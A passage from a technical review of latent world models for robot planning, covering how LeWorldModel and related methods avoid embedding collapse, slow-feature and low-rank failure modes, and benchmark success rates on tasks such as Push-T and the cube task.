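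*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) summarises the conditions, which are demanding: the parts of the state must evolve independently, noise must be additive, and the distribution of states must stay the same from one step to the next. For a Gaussian state, these conditions mean that each part drifts back towards its average while random noise pushes it away. A robot pushing a cube into a drawer violates the first condition, because the cube moves only when the arm touches it.

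### LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues applied SIGReg to planning in March 2026. LeWorldModel's loss has only two terms,

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted next embedding, Z contains the embeddings in the batch and λ is 0.1. SIGReg uses 1,024 directions. Gradients pass through the target, and there is no EMA encoder, so SIGReg is the only explicit safeguard against collapse. The model has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It embeds each image as 192 numbers.

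The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, predicts where each one ends and keeps the 30 with the smallest squared distance to the goal embedding. It then fits the Gaussian to those 30 and draws again, up to 30 times on Push-T and 10 times on the other tasks. Each plan covers 25 environment steps, and the agent carries out all of them before planning again. Each goal comes from 25 steps later in a recorded episode, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it, so it can plan twice per goal.

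Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on four tasks: Two-Room, the block-pushing task Push-T, Reacher (a two-joint arm) and a cube-moving task from the benchmark OGBench. They compared it mainly with PLDM and DINO-WM, which plans with a frozen, pretrained image encoder. On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials and PLDM in 78%. DINO-WM reached 92% using extra readings of the agent's own state. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

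Zhao, Nie and colleagues later retrained LeWorldModel with six random seeds in *Sub-JEPA* (2026). The table shows their results next to Maes and colleagues' figures for PLDM and for DINO-WM without the extra readings.

| Success rate (%) | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| DINO-WM | 100.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 |
| LeWorldModel, retrained | 84.3 | 82.7 | 84.7 | 67.3 |
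| Sub-JEPA | 95.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 |

LeWorldModel's lead over PLDM on Push-T is only about 7 points here. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) obtained 94% for LeWorldModel and 78% for PLDM, close to the original figures, in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform by an overlapping team.

SIGReg probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 78%. When the planner improved its actions by gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, LeWorldModel reached 84% and PLDM 80%. PLDM also has six loss weights. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on Push-T and used the best one for all four tasks, whereas PLDM's developers had tuned the weights for each environment.

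The clearer advantage of LeWorldModel is that it has only one weight to tune, λ. Its success rate on Push-T stayed above 80% for any λ from 0.01 to 0.2. At 0.5 it dropped sharply, because the Gaussian penalty outweighed the prediction loss.

Both kinds of penalty shape only the embeddings of the training data. In a robustness test on the *stable-worldmodel* platform, LeWorldModel and PLDM each solved 50.8% of Push-T trials with the usual colours and 6% after the background changed colour.

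### Why the simplest task went worst

Two-Room is the simplest of the four tasks, yet LeWorldModel did worse there than PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that the environment has too little variety to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. To satisfy SIGReg, the encoder would have to turn the two coordinates of the agent's position into 192 independent embedding coordinates, which is impossible. It can get closer by bending the two-dimensional floor plan through the latent space, as the curved embedding did with the corridor, but the bends distort distances.

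The encoder kept the agent's position. A linear probe, a simple model trained to predict the position from the embedding, produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.996 with the true value for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. Maes and colleagues conclude that the gap must come from something else, such as the predictor or the planner. But a probe can recover the position from directions that contribute little to the planning cost. In a 192-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, two directions supply only about 1% of the average squared distance.

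Sub-JEPA tests the suggestion by relaxing the penalty. Zhao and colleagues apply SIGReg within random subspaces that stay fixed throughout training. On Two-Room they used 32 subspaces with six dimensions each. A full Gaussian penalty fixes all 18,528 distinct entries of the covariance matrix, whereas the subspace penalties impose only 672 conditions on those entries. Complete collapse still violates these conditions, but the embedding no longer has to use all 192 directions.

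Success on Two-Room rose from 84.3% to 95.0%. It was 87.0% with one subspace covering the whole latent space, so most of the gain came from dividing the space. The effective rank fell most on Two-Room and the cube task, which also had the largest gains. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and Zhao and colleagues chose the number of subspaces by comparing success rates on validation data. Still, the results agree with Hu's finding that Sense planned better than methods with higher effective ranks. *JEPA Dots* (2026), a model for controlling robots through language instructions, later used the subspace penalty with eight subspaces of 24 dimensions.

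In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the distances are at fault. They trained several world models on Two-Room and tested them on new routes through the same rooms. Prediction error fell on the new routes, but the image-based models planned worse, while models given the agent's true position planned as well as before. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned latent spaces distort the differences between states that matter for planning. The image-based models included DINO-WM, which has no Gaussian penalty, so the penalty can't be the only cause of such distortion.

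## Embeddings that vary between episodes but not within them

Suppose half of all episodes take place in front of a red wall and half in front of a blue one. The encoder outputs −1 for red and +1 for blue, whatever the robot is doing. Across a batch, this embedding has a variance of 1, so it satisfies the variance penalty. Within an episode it never changes, so the distance to a goal image stays at 0 if the goal has the same wall and at 2 if it has the other.

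The prediction loss favours an encoder that records the wall colour over one that tracks the robot. Suppose the wall behind the corridor is red in some episodes and blue in others, and both embeddings are scaled to have variance 1. The position embedding is then (x − 5)/3.16. Because the robot slips one time in ten, even the best prediction of its next embedding has an average squared error of 0.009. The wall embedding has an error of 0 with a predictor that repeats its input, because the colour stays the same throughout an episode.

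Mixtures of the two can be almost as bad. If position supplies only 1% of the variance, distances along the corridor shrink to a tenth. The whole corridor is then 0.32 long, so all eleven positions pass a success threshold of 0.5. A planner with a goal from the same episode could still rank positions, because the wall contributes equally to both embeddings and cancels. But the differences between positions are so small that prediction errors can easily exceed them.

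### A dot in front of frozen noise

The finding comes from *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, which trains models on videos of a moving dot. Each video has 17 frames, and the recorded actions move the dot. The background noise either changes in every frame or stays the same throughout the video. After training, a linear probe tests whether the dot's position can be recovered from the embeddings.

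With changing noise, the probe located the dot well, whether training used VICReg's penalties or SimCLR's contrastive loss. With frozen noise, both methods failed, even when tuned separately for each noise level. Changing noise does little harm because it is unpredictable, so encoding it raises the prediction error. Encoding frozen noise doesn't raise that error, and it lowers the contrastive loss because the negatives came from other videos with different noise.

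A single motionless object can have the same effect. In a second experiment, one dot followed the actions, one moved at random, and one stayed still, in a different position in each video. With VICReg's penalties, the position error was 0.07 for the motionless dot and 0.28 for the controlled one. Always guessing the centre of the square, which has sides of length 1, gives an error of about 0.3.

### From toy videos to robots

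The original analysis assumed Gaussian noise and a predictor that had learned to copy its input. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result in an appendix to *H-JEPA*. It covers any penalty that depends only on the distribution of the pooled embeddings, such as VICReg's penalties or SIGReg. If backgrounds vary enough, an encoder can give each background its own point so that the points together follow any distribution the penalty accepts. All frames of an episode share one point, so the penalty and the prediction error are both zero. With a limited number of scenes, the points match the distribution only approximately, but a test on a single batch can't detect the difference.

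They also prove that the prediction error is at least the variance that would remain in the next embedding for someone who knew the full state and the action. This bound is zero for an embedding of the background and positive for an embedding of an arm that sometimes slips. It is also zero for an arm that follows its commands exactly, and in that case the theorem doesn't establish whether training will encode the arm or the background.

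Models trained on real robot video encoded mainly the background. Zhang and colleagues used DROID, a collection of recordings of people steering robot arms, in which the scene, lighting and objects change between episodes. They trained fifteen models with five different SIGReg weights and no other safeguard. In all fifteen, the predictor's output came to depend very little on the actions, and substituting actions from another episode changed it by less than 5%. In the runs that lasted beyond epoch 50, only 0.8 to 1.6% of the embedding variance was within episodes.

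DROID has no simulator, so these models never controlled a robot. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how closely the planned path of the gripper followed the human operator's path. A perfect match scores 100%, not moving scores 0%, and a worse path scores below zero. One of the collapsed configurations ended at −81%.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, isolated the effect of the background in simulation. In OGBench's cube-moving task, they replaced everything more than a metre from the camera with a different photograph for each episode. The arm, the cube and the physics stayed the same. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 74% to 52%. A probe's average error in locating the cube rose from 1.3 cm to 10.5 cm, so the embedding had lost information as well as scale.

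This problem can also occur in larger robot models. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to predict future embeddings and output robot actions at the same time. It reports that training can gradually erase information about motion even when other safeguards keep the embeddings of different scenes distinct.

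A preference for slow features is useful when the agent can change those features. H-JEPA stacks several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the upper levels dropped the quickly changing leg positions and kept the robot's location. The camera and background were fixed, so location was the slowest-changing feature left to encode. LeWorldModel reached 18% of its goals in the maze, and a three-level H-JEPA reached 73%. A planner that used only the lowest level's predictions, but measured distance to the goal in the second level's latent space, reached 31%, so part of the gain came from how distance was measured.

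### Requiring change over time

The SIGReg and VICReg penalties often compare different episodes at the same time step, which is why they miss this collapse. One remedy is to also measure the spread over time within each episode. In the two-wall example, the variance within each episode is 0, so a penalty on low variance there would be at its maximum.

A mild version pools all frames of all episodes into one SIGReg test. Under slow-feature collapse, an episode of T frames contributes T copies of the same point. Zhang and colleagues show that this makes the penalty T times as large as for independent Gaussian embeddings. But their fifteen DROID models used this pooled test and collapsed anyway. When the penalty's weight was increased 16-fold, plans still became clearly worse than not moving, but at epoch 48 instead of epoch 7.

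Pooling did better in simulation. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) put a wood texture behind LeWorldModel's four tasks and used a different part of it for each episode. Pooling raised average planning success from 20.4% with the usual SIGReg to 41.7%, still far below what other remedies achieved.

A stricter version applies SIGReg along the time axis only. In a simulated game of Pong, the resulting embedding retained information about the ball after tuning but lost information about the bats and the score. In a golf game, it lost nearly everything. This may be partly because episodes differ in how much happens. An encoder that gives a walk along the whole corridor a variance of 1 gives a walk from position 4 to position 6 a variance of 0.07. Raising the shorter walk's variance to 1 would distort the distances.

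Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the encoder directly for the squared change between consecutive embeddings. With this reward, a feature is worth encoding if the reward's weight is above θ, the share of the feature's squared change that remains unpredictable. In the corridor, the average squared step is 0.9 and the unavoidable error is 0.09, so position has a θ of 0.1. A light that takes a random brightness in every frame has a θ of 0.5. Any weight between 0.1 and 0.5 would select position and reject the light.

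On DROID, this window was very narrow. In a model that had not collapsed, the encoded features had a θ of 0.51, about the same as random flicker. The reward for change kept the predictor from ignoring the actions. With the two larger weights, the embeddings also avoided slow-feature collapse, with 84% and 92% of their variance within episodes. However, none of the three weights produced plans that were reliably better than not moving.

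### Comparing moments of the same episode

In contrastive learning, a simpler change is to take the negatives from the same episode. The background is then the same for all candidates and can't help identify the match. In a 17-frame video, an encoder that represents only the background has a loss of about log 17, or 2.83, the same as a constant encoder. With negatives from other videos, its loss could be close to zero.

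*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) tested this on the moving dot and on real videos of a swinging pendulum. With negatives from other videos, the probe's error rose towards that of random guessing as the frozen noise got stronger. With negatives from the same video, the error stayed close to that of an encoder trained directly on the true positions or angles.

Taking negatives from the same video worked when the noise changed very quickly or very slowly, but less well when the noise lasted about as long as the video. Such noise is predictable from frame to frame but still changes enough to tell distant frames apart. Longer videos reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. The method also needs each episode to cover a wide range of states. If a movement repeats, the loss pushes the embeddings of identical states apart.

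Chen and colleagues soften such false negatives with optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of an image has moved. For each step, they take the true next frame and six other frames from the same episode:

1. The model predicts the change in the embedding, ẑ_{t+1} − z_t.
2. The cosine similarity between this change and each candidate's change, z_j − z_t, gives each candidate a probability.
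3. Optical flow measures the motion from the current frame to each candidate. The more this resembles the motion to the true next frame, the higher the candidate's target probability.
4. The loss pulls the probabilities from step 2 towards the targets from step 3.

A frame that shows nearly the same movement as the true next frame therefore counts as nearly correct.

| Planning success (%) | Cube | Cube, random backgrounds | LIBERO-Object |
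|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 74 | 52 | 14 |
| + InfoNCE within the episode | – | 56 | 34 |
| + motion-guided loss | 76 | 78 | 54 |
| Motion-guided loss without SIGReg | – | 58 | 14 |
| PLDM | 65 | 62 | 38 |
| SMWM | 84 | 78 | 40 |

On LIBERO-Object, a robot task with several objects in view, ordinary InfoNCE gives only a small gain with random backgrounds, equal to two more successes if Chen and colleagues ran 50 trials, as they did for the original cube task. The motion-guided loss does much better but still needs SIGReg. This may be because cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss doesn't control the size of changes within an episode. The method also assumes a still background, since any movement there would also appear in the optical flow.

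MotionJEPA removes the background by subtracting consecutive frames. The difference image, o_{t+1} − o_t, is blank wherever nothing moved. A second encoder turns this image into a vector d_t, and a small network has to predict d_t from the ordinary embeddings z_t and z_{t+1}, which it can do only if they contain what changed. SIGReg keeps d_t from collapsing, and a weaker SIGReg term on z_t helps it retain features that don't move. Without the term on z_t, average success on the tasks with wood backgrounds fell from 81.8% to 65.4%.

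| Success with wood backgrounds (%) | Cube | Push-T | Reacher | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 43.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.8 |
| SIGReg pooled over time | 55.2 | 14.4 | 49.2 | 48.0 |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0 | 83.6 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| MotionJEPA | 78.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 99.6 |
| MotionJEPA + inverse dynamics | 80.8 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 100.0 |

These goals were 25 steps away. At 50 steps, MotionJEPA averaged 70.3% and inverse dynamics 59.3%. MotionJEPA's safeguard against collapse doesn't use the recorded actions, though its predictor does. A weakness is that difference images contain everything that moves, including people and shadows unrelated to the task.

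### Recovering the action

Inverse dynamics kept SGI's Atari embeddings from collapsing. It works against slow-feature collapse because the embeddings must predict the action, which can't be inferred from the background. Suppose a step left is coded as −1 and a step right as +1, and the agent chooses each half of the time. If the encoder represents only the wall, the embeddings before and after a step are the same for both actions. The best guess is then the average, 0, so the squared error is always 1. If the encoder represents the position, the embeddings reveal the action unless the agent slips, and the average error falls to about 0.1.

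Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under slow-feature collapse, the error in predicting actions is at least the variance in the actions that the background doesn't explain. If the actions have variance 1 and don't depend on the scene, and this error has a weight of 50, collapse adds 50 to the loss. Larger batches don't reduce this penalty. But it disappears if the robot always moves to the right when the wall is red and to the left when it is blue, because the wall's color then predicts the action.

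On DROID, adding inverse dynamics raised the path score to about 31%, but SIGReg was still necessary. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 models with different combinations of safeguards. Without SIGReg, the effective rank stayed between 1 and 14 out of 384 at every inverse-dynamics weight. With SIGReg but without inverse dynamics, the rank was high, but the plans were hardly better than not moving. Putting a stop-gradient on the target embeddings made no difference. Each combination had only one training run, but the gaps were large.

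It makes sense that both terms are needed, because inverse dynamics doesn't fix the scale of the embedding. A network that can amplify small differences can predict the action as well from a position encoder with c = 0.001 as from one with c = 1.

Two other world models from 2026, SMWM (Sensorimotor World Models) and Delta-JEPA, nevertheless use inverse dynamics as their only safeguard. SMWM predicts the action from two consecutive embeddings, and Delta-JEPA predicts it from the difference between them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SMWM lost only 6 points when the backgrounds became random, and it matched the motion-guided loss on those backgrounds. So inverse dynamics can be enough on some data, though it was not enough on DROID.

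Sobal and colleagues had already included inverse dynamics in PLDM, which lost only 3 points with random backgrounds. The benefit of the inverse dynamics term is hard to see when the background never changes, because SIGReg can then prevent slow-feature collapse by itself. For the same reason, searching for the best loss weights on Push-T, as Maes and colleagues did for PLDM, reveals little about how much weight inverse dynamics needs in varied scenes.

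### Objects that the agent does not move directly

An action can be inferred from whatever it changes immediately, such as the joints of a robot arm, so an encoder can satisfy the inverse dynamics objective without representing anything else. In the experiment with three dots, inverse dynamics gave an error of 0.035 in locating the controlled dot, but 0.272 for the motionless dot, close to the error from guessing.

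Karmann and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong, where the agent controls both bats. The table shows how well a powerful probe recovered each feature from the embedding. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing the average.

| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
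| SMWM | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The random network in the first row preserved all three features fairly well, so training LeWorldModel and SMWM removed information that was present at the start. In a running game, LeWorldModel first learned to represent the player's dinosaur and then lost it between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps, while the loss showed no sign of a problem. Tuning helped LeWorldModel considerably in Pong but hardly at all in the golf game, where SMWM kept the player's ball but lost the moving obstacles that the player has to avoid. Karmann and colleagues add that inverse dynamics may also work poorly for tasks in which an action takes effect only after a delay.

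For a robot that has to put a cube in a drawer, the worst case would be an embedding of the arm alone, because the goal distance would then not depend on the cube. This need not happen, since SMWM had the highest success rate (84%) on the original cube task in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Inverse dynamics neither requires the encoder to keep the cube nor penalises it for doing so. On LIBERO-Object, which has more objects in view, SMWM did worse than the motion-guided loss.

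*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence. Adding action prediction to LeWorldModel raised success from 88.4% to 92.8% on Two-Room, where only the agent moves, but lowered it from 73.2% to 69.1% on the cube task. The lower score would be consistent with the embedding neglecting the cube, but success fell by a similar amount on Reacher, which contains only an arm, from 86.4% to 82.4%. Results on the cube task and Reacher varied by about 4 to 7 points between random seeds, so neither fall is strong evidence.

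The full AVL method adds a second training stage, in which the current image receives slight noise but the target is still the embedding of the clean future image. The network that predicts the action is frozen, but its loss still trains the encoder. This prevents the encoder from ignoring the noise by discarding the effects of actions. Success on the cube task rose to 78.2%. On Push-T with strong image noise, the success rate was 81.5%, compared with 15.3% for LeWorldModel.

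Without inverse dynamics, an encoder can instead omit what the agent controls. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. A white ball bounces by itself, and the agent has to steer a red one to a target. The embeddings had not collapsed. Distances between embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with distances between positions of the white ball, but −0.001 with those of the red one. With targets four steps away, the planner succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

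This embedding varies within each episode, so a check on variance over time would miss the fault. The distance to the goal changes as the white ball moves, and the agent can't influence it. Inverse dynamics should force the encoder to represent the red ball, since only that ball reveals the action, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. They instead trained a small extra network to recover the balls' positions from the embedding. When several balls look alike, their positions have no fixed order, so the training target is a sum of sines and cosines of all the positions, which is the same in any order.

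With this extra target, the correlation for the red ball rose to 0.43 and planning success to 92.4%. Training requires the locations of the important objects, which came from the simulator in these experiments. On four standard tasks, the gains were only 2 to 5 points. A low correlation also doesn't always mean that planning will fail. On Reacher and the cube task, two of the four, it was close to zero with and without the extra target, yet the planner succeeded in 66 to 90% of trials.

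## Goal distinctions lost in low-rank embeddings

An embedding can change at every step of an episode but vary along only a few directions. The distance to the goal then depends almost entirely on a few features of the state.

### How contrastive training loses directions

Contrastive training doesn't prevent embeddings from collapsing along some directions, as SimCLR showed. Using simplified linear models, Jing and colleagues traced this collapse to strong augmentation and implicit regularisation.

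Jing and colleagues model augmentation, the random changes that turn one picture into a matching pair, as noise added to the input. For an encoder with a single layer of weights W, gradient descent on the InfoNCE loss gives

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁),

where Σ₀ measures how much different images vary in each direction and Σ₁ how much the augmentation varies. Both give more weight to examples that the encoder still confuses. Along a direction with an image variance of 1 and an augmentation variance of 0.5, the weights grow at a rate of 0.5. With an augmentation variance of 2, the rate is −1 and the weights decay towards zero.

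This could affect agents that use random crops. If the crops shift the picture by more than a cube usually moves, the loss favours an encoder that discards the cube's position in the frame. The encoder could still keep the cube's position relative to the arm, because a crop shifts both together.

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of gradient descent to find solutions with few directions even when nothing in the loss asks for them. It needs at least two layers. In a two-layer linear encoder, training aligns the layers, so that each direction of the input passes through one stretching factor in each layer, σ₁ and σ₂. These grow as

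dσ₁/dt = κσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = κσ₂σ₁²,

where κ is positive if the augmentation is weak. When the two factors are equal, growth is proportional to their cube, so large factors pull away from small ones. Suppose κ stays at 1, one direction starts with both factors at 0.5, and another starts with both at 0.05. By the time the larger factors have grown fivefold, the smaller ones have grown by 0.5%. The ratio between the variances of the two directions has risen from 10,000 to about 6 million. In a one-layer encoder, both directions would have grown by the same proportion.

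How many directions an embedding loses depends on the layer it comes from. Like VICReg, SimCLR applies its loss to the output of an extra network, called a projector, that researchers discard after training. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, the encoder's own output lost directions without a projector but kept them with one. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) likewise reports collapse after the projector but not before it. An agent that measures goal distance before the projector therefore keeps more directions, but the loss did not train those distances directly.

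### An arm that outweighs an object

Suppose a latent space stores the arm's position multiplied by 10 and the object's position multiplied by 0.1. The squared latent distance to the goal is then

100 × (arm error)² + 0.01 × (object error)².

The penalty is 0.01 when the arm is exactly right and the object is one unit off, but 0.25 when the object is right and the arm is 0.05 units off. A planner choosing between these outcomes leaves the object where it is. An object error of one unit counts as much as an arm error of 0.01 units. With a success threshold of 0.5 on the latent distance, the object can be almost five units off and the agent still appears to have reached its goal.

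An action sequence that put both the arm and the object in place would have a cost of 0, and the planner would choose it. But moving an object takes many steps, so a planner with a short horizon may have no such sequence among its candidates. Pushing the object may also require the arm to leave its goal pose, which raises the cost at first.

In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) describe the same behaviour in LEXA, an agent that practises reaching goal images inside a learned world model. When its reward was the cosine similarity between embeddings, the policies neglected objects. They attribute this partly to the robot's direct control over its own pose, which makes matching the pose the easiest part of the reward to earn. The cosine reward worked well when the goal was only a body pose and the scene contained no objects.

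For scenes with objects, they replaced the cosine with a network that predicts how many time steps separate two images. If the arm can correct its error in one step but needs 20 steps to push the object into place, the two outcomes above have distances of 1 and 20, so the preference reverses.

### Missing information and missing weight

In the arm-and-object example, a decoder can recover the object's position exactly by multiplying the second coordinate by 10. If the encoder had dropped the position entirely, as happened with the key in the corridor, no change to the distance formula would help.

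Hu and colleagues prove that perfect decodability guarantees almost nothing about distance. In their counterexample, d_q of the d_z latent coordinates hold the task state multiplied by α, and the others hold independent noise with variance 1. The correlation between squared latent distance and squared distance in task state is

1 / √(1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴·d_q)).

In the example, if we treat the arm as the noise and assume that both positions are independent Gaussians with equal variance, α is 0.01 and the correlation between latent distance and object distance is 0.0001.

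The formula also shows that a full-rank embedding can have the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe the state of the cube task with nine numbers. Even if all 192 directions of LeWorldModel's embedding had equal variance, so that α = 1, the correlation would be only 0.22.

Equalising the variances would therefore fix only the two-coordinate example. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* found that plain Euclidean distance worked better than a Mahalanobis distance, which weights the latent dimensions differently.

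LeWorldModel shows both faults on the cube task, where its latent distances were unrelated to task state. Linear probes recovered the cube's position with an R² of 0.99 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average). But for one of the two numbers that encode the gripper's rotation, the probe had an R² of −0.26, worse than guessing.

### Training distances to match the task

To give the task state more weight, Hu and colleagues developed SCALE (State-CAlibrated Latent Embeddings). It adds a term to LeWorldModel's prediction loss and SIGReg penalty. Each training step has three parts:

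1. Sample 4,096 pairs of frames, half from the same short clip and half from different episodes.
2. For each pair, compute the squared latent distance and the squared difference in task state, with every state variable scaled to the same variance.
3. Add 1 minus the correlation between the two lists to the loss, with a weight of 0.1.

The simulator supplies the task state during training, but planning still uses only images and takes no longer. SCALE still needs SIGReg to prevent complete collapse, because a correlation ignores overall scale and is undefined when all embeddings coincide. In that case the training code sets the new term to zero.

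To separate how much the state affects latent distances from whether the embedding encodes it, Hu and colleagues also trained a control model in which a small extra network predicts the same state variables from the embedding. This makes the state easy to decode but doesn't require it to affect distances. In the table, alignment is the rank correlation between latent distance and difference in task state. The success rates are averages over five search budgets, from 30 to 9,000 simulated action sequences per plan, using a more sample-efficient version of the cross-entropy method.

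| Task | Alignment: LeWorldModel | Alignment: state prediction | Alignment: SCALE | Success (%): LeWorldModel | Success (%): state prediction | Success (%): SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
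| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

Two-Room gives the clearest evidence that weight matters. Probes could already recover the agent's position, and predicting it added less than one point, while SCALE added ten. This suggests that distorted distances, rather than missing information, caused LeWorldModel's poor results on its simplest task.

The results on the other tasks are less clear. On Push-T, state prediction helped as much as SCALE although alignment hardly changed. It also reduced the model's prediction error by 23%, which may explain the gain. On the cube task, both methods made the gripper's rotation decodable, so part of their gain may come from information that LeWorldModel lacked. With the ordinary cross-entropy method, SCALE's gains were smaller on every task except Two-Room, and only 0.3 points on Reacher.

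High alignment doesn't guarantee good planning either. On PointMaze, DINO-WM succeeded in 90.4% of trials with an alignment of 0.50, while SCALE succeeded in 83.4% with an alignment of 0.80. Raising the weight of SCALE's extra term from 0.1 to 1 increased success on Two-Room from 92.9% to 95.5% but lowered it on PointMaze from 83.4% to 75.2%, below the 80.2% without the term. Success may have dropped on PointMaze because the task state included the ball's position but not its velocity, so a strong term could crowd out information the predictor needs. These comparisons used one training run per setting.

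A person must also choose the state variables for SCALE. For the cube task, six of the nine numbers describe the gripper and three describe the cube's position. Because all nine have the same variance, the cube contributes only a third of the average squared distance that SCALE is meant to match. This is far better than in the arm-and-object example, but an arm error can still outweigh a cube error.

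### Rounding the embedding

Another way to keep directions in use is to quantise the embedding, which means rounding each of its numbers to one of a few levels. Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024), in *iQRL*, combine this with self-prediction and an EMA target. Each encoder output v becomes

round(⌊L/2⌋ · tanh(v)),

where L sets the number of levels. With L = 5, the possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training treats it as if it left its input unchanged.

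Scannell and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that observe numbers such as joint angles instead of images. On four tasks, the rank of the embeddings stayed close to its maximum with quantisation and fell without it. Removing quantisation slowed learning on three of the tasks, and on Dog Run, where a simulated dog has 38 action inputs, the agent failed to learn at all. Replacing quantisation with reward prediction didn't preserve the rank.

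An encoder can still collapse under quantisation, since a constant encoder produces a constant code. But differences between states can't remain in the embedding at a tiny scale, because two codes are either identical or at least one level apart. In the corridor, with φ(x) = c·x and five levels, all eleven positions round to 0 at c = 0.02. At c = 0.04, positions 7 to 10 round to 1 and the rest to 0. At c = 1, the tanh saturates and positions 1 to 10 all share the top level.

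This also limits how far one coordinate can outweigh another. In the arm-and-object example, the encoder could no longer multiply the arm's position by 10, but it could still give the arm hundreds of coordinates and the object only a few, with much the same effect on distance. The embedding could have a high rank despite this imbalance, because a direction counts towards rank whether its variance is large or small. iQRL's policies learned from the environment's reward, so these experiments don't test whether quantised embeddings make good goal spaces.

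The form of the code also affects distance. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) compared quantised vectors with one-hot codes, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two different one-hot codes are √2 apart, so a goal distance would show whether the codes match but not how close they are. Quantised vectors can preserve order. For example, if three states have the codes (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the second is half as far from the third as the first is.

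Their world model predicts the next code by classification, assigning a probability to each possible code. On continuous control tasks, this worked better than predicting continuous embeddings by regression, and quantised vectors worked better than one-hot codes. However, the model also learned to predict reward, and its planner used predicted rewards and values rather than distance to a goal embedding.

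### When a few directions are enough

For image encoders, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* reports that rank is a good indicator of performance on later tasks. Rank is less reliable for control, because the state of an environment may have only a few dimensions. SCALE concentrated more of the embedding's variance in the leading directions than LeWorldModel did on most tasks, yet it planned better.

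Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trained encoders with ten different methods and counted the directions whose eigenvalue exceeded 0.0001. In a maze, five of the methods, including an autoencoder, inverse dynamics and self-prediction, kept only 15 to 38% of their 100 directions, while the other five kept all of them. The agent's coordinates (x, y) describe the state completely, so an encoder could have kept only two directions without losing information. Touati and colleagues add that a penalty on low rank wouldn't necessarily help, since an encoder could avoid it by keeping x and y and enlarging irrelevant features.

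The five low-rank methods nevertheless failed in the maze, scoring below 10 while the full-rank methods scored above 500. Touati and colleagues attribute this to how their agents use the features rather than to lost information. These agents can only represent a reward that is a weighted sum of features. A weighted sum of x and y is a tilted plane, which is highest at the edge of the maze and can't single out a goal in the middle. A latent-distance reward doesn't have this restriction, because it can compute the distance to any goal from x and y, although that distance would ignore the walls.

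Their results for a four-legged robot show more clearly that a higher-rank embedding doesn't always perform better. An encoder trained to predict the next state kept 15% of its 50 directions but had the highest score of the ten methods on three of four tasks. The inverse dynamics encoder kept 30% and had the lowest score on all four.

Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, deliberately limited the number of directions by inserting a fixed projection between the encoder and the rest of the agent. The projection's directions were perpendicular and of equal length. On simple control tasks, two dimensions were enough to match an unrestricted agent, but one was too few. Atari games and simulated robots needed more, but still far fewer than the encoder's 256 or 512 outputs. The unrestricted agents also learned well with a fairly low effective rank. When the projection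 was trainable, performance on the Atari game Phoenix could collapse, and the effective rank fell sharply at the same time.

These embeddings only had to support good actions on fixed tasks, which is not enough for a goal space. In Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link arm, a two-dimensional embedding was enough to solve the task, but it can't represent every combination of the two joints' angles and speeds.

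## Reconstruction of observations

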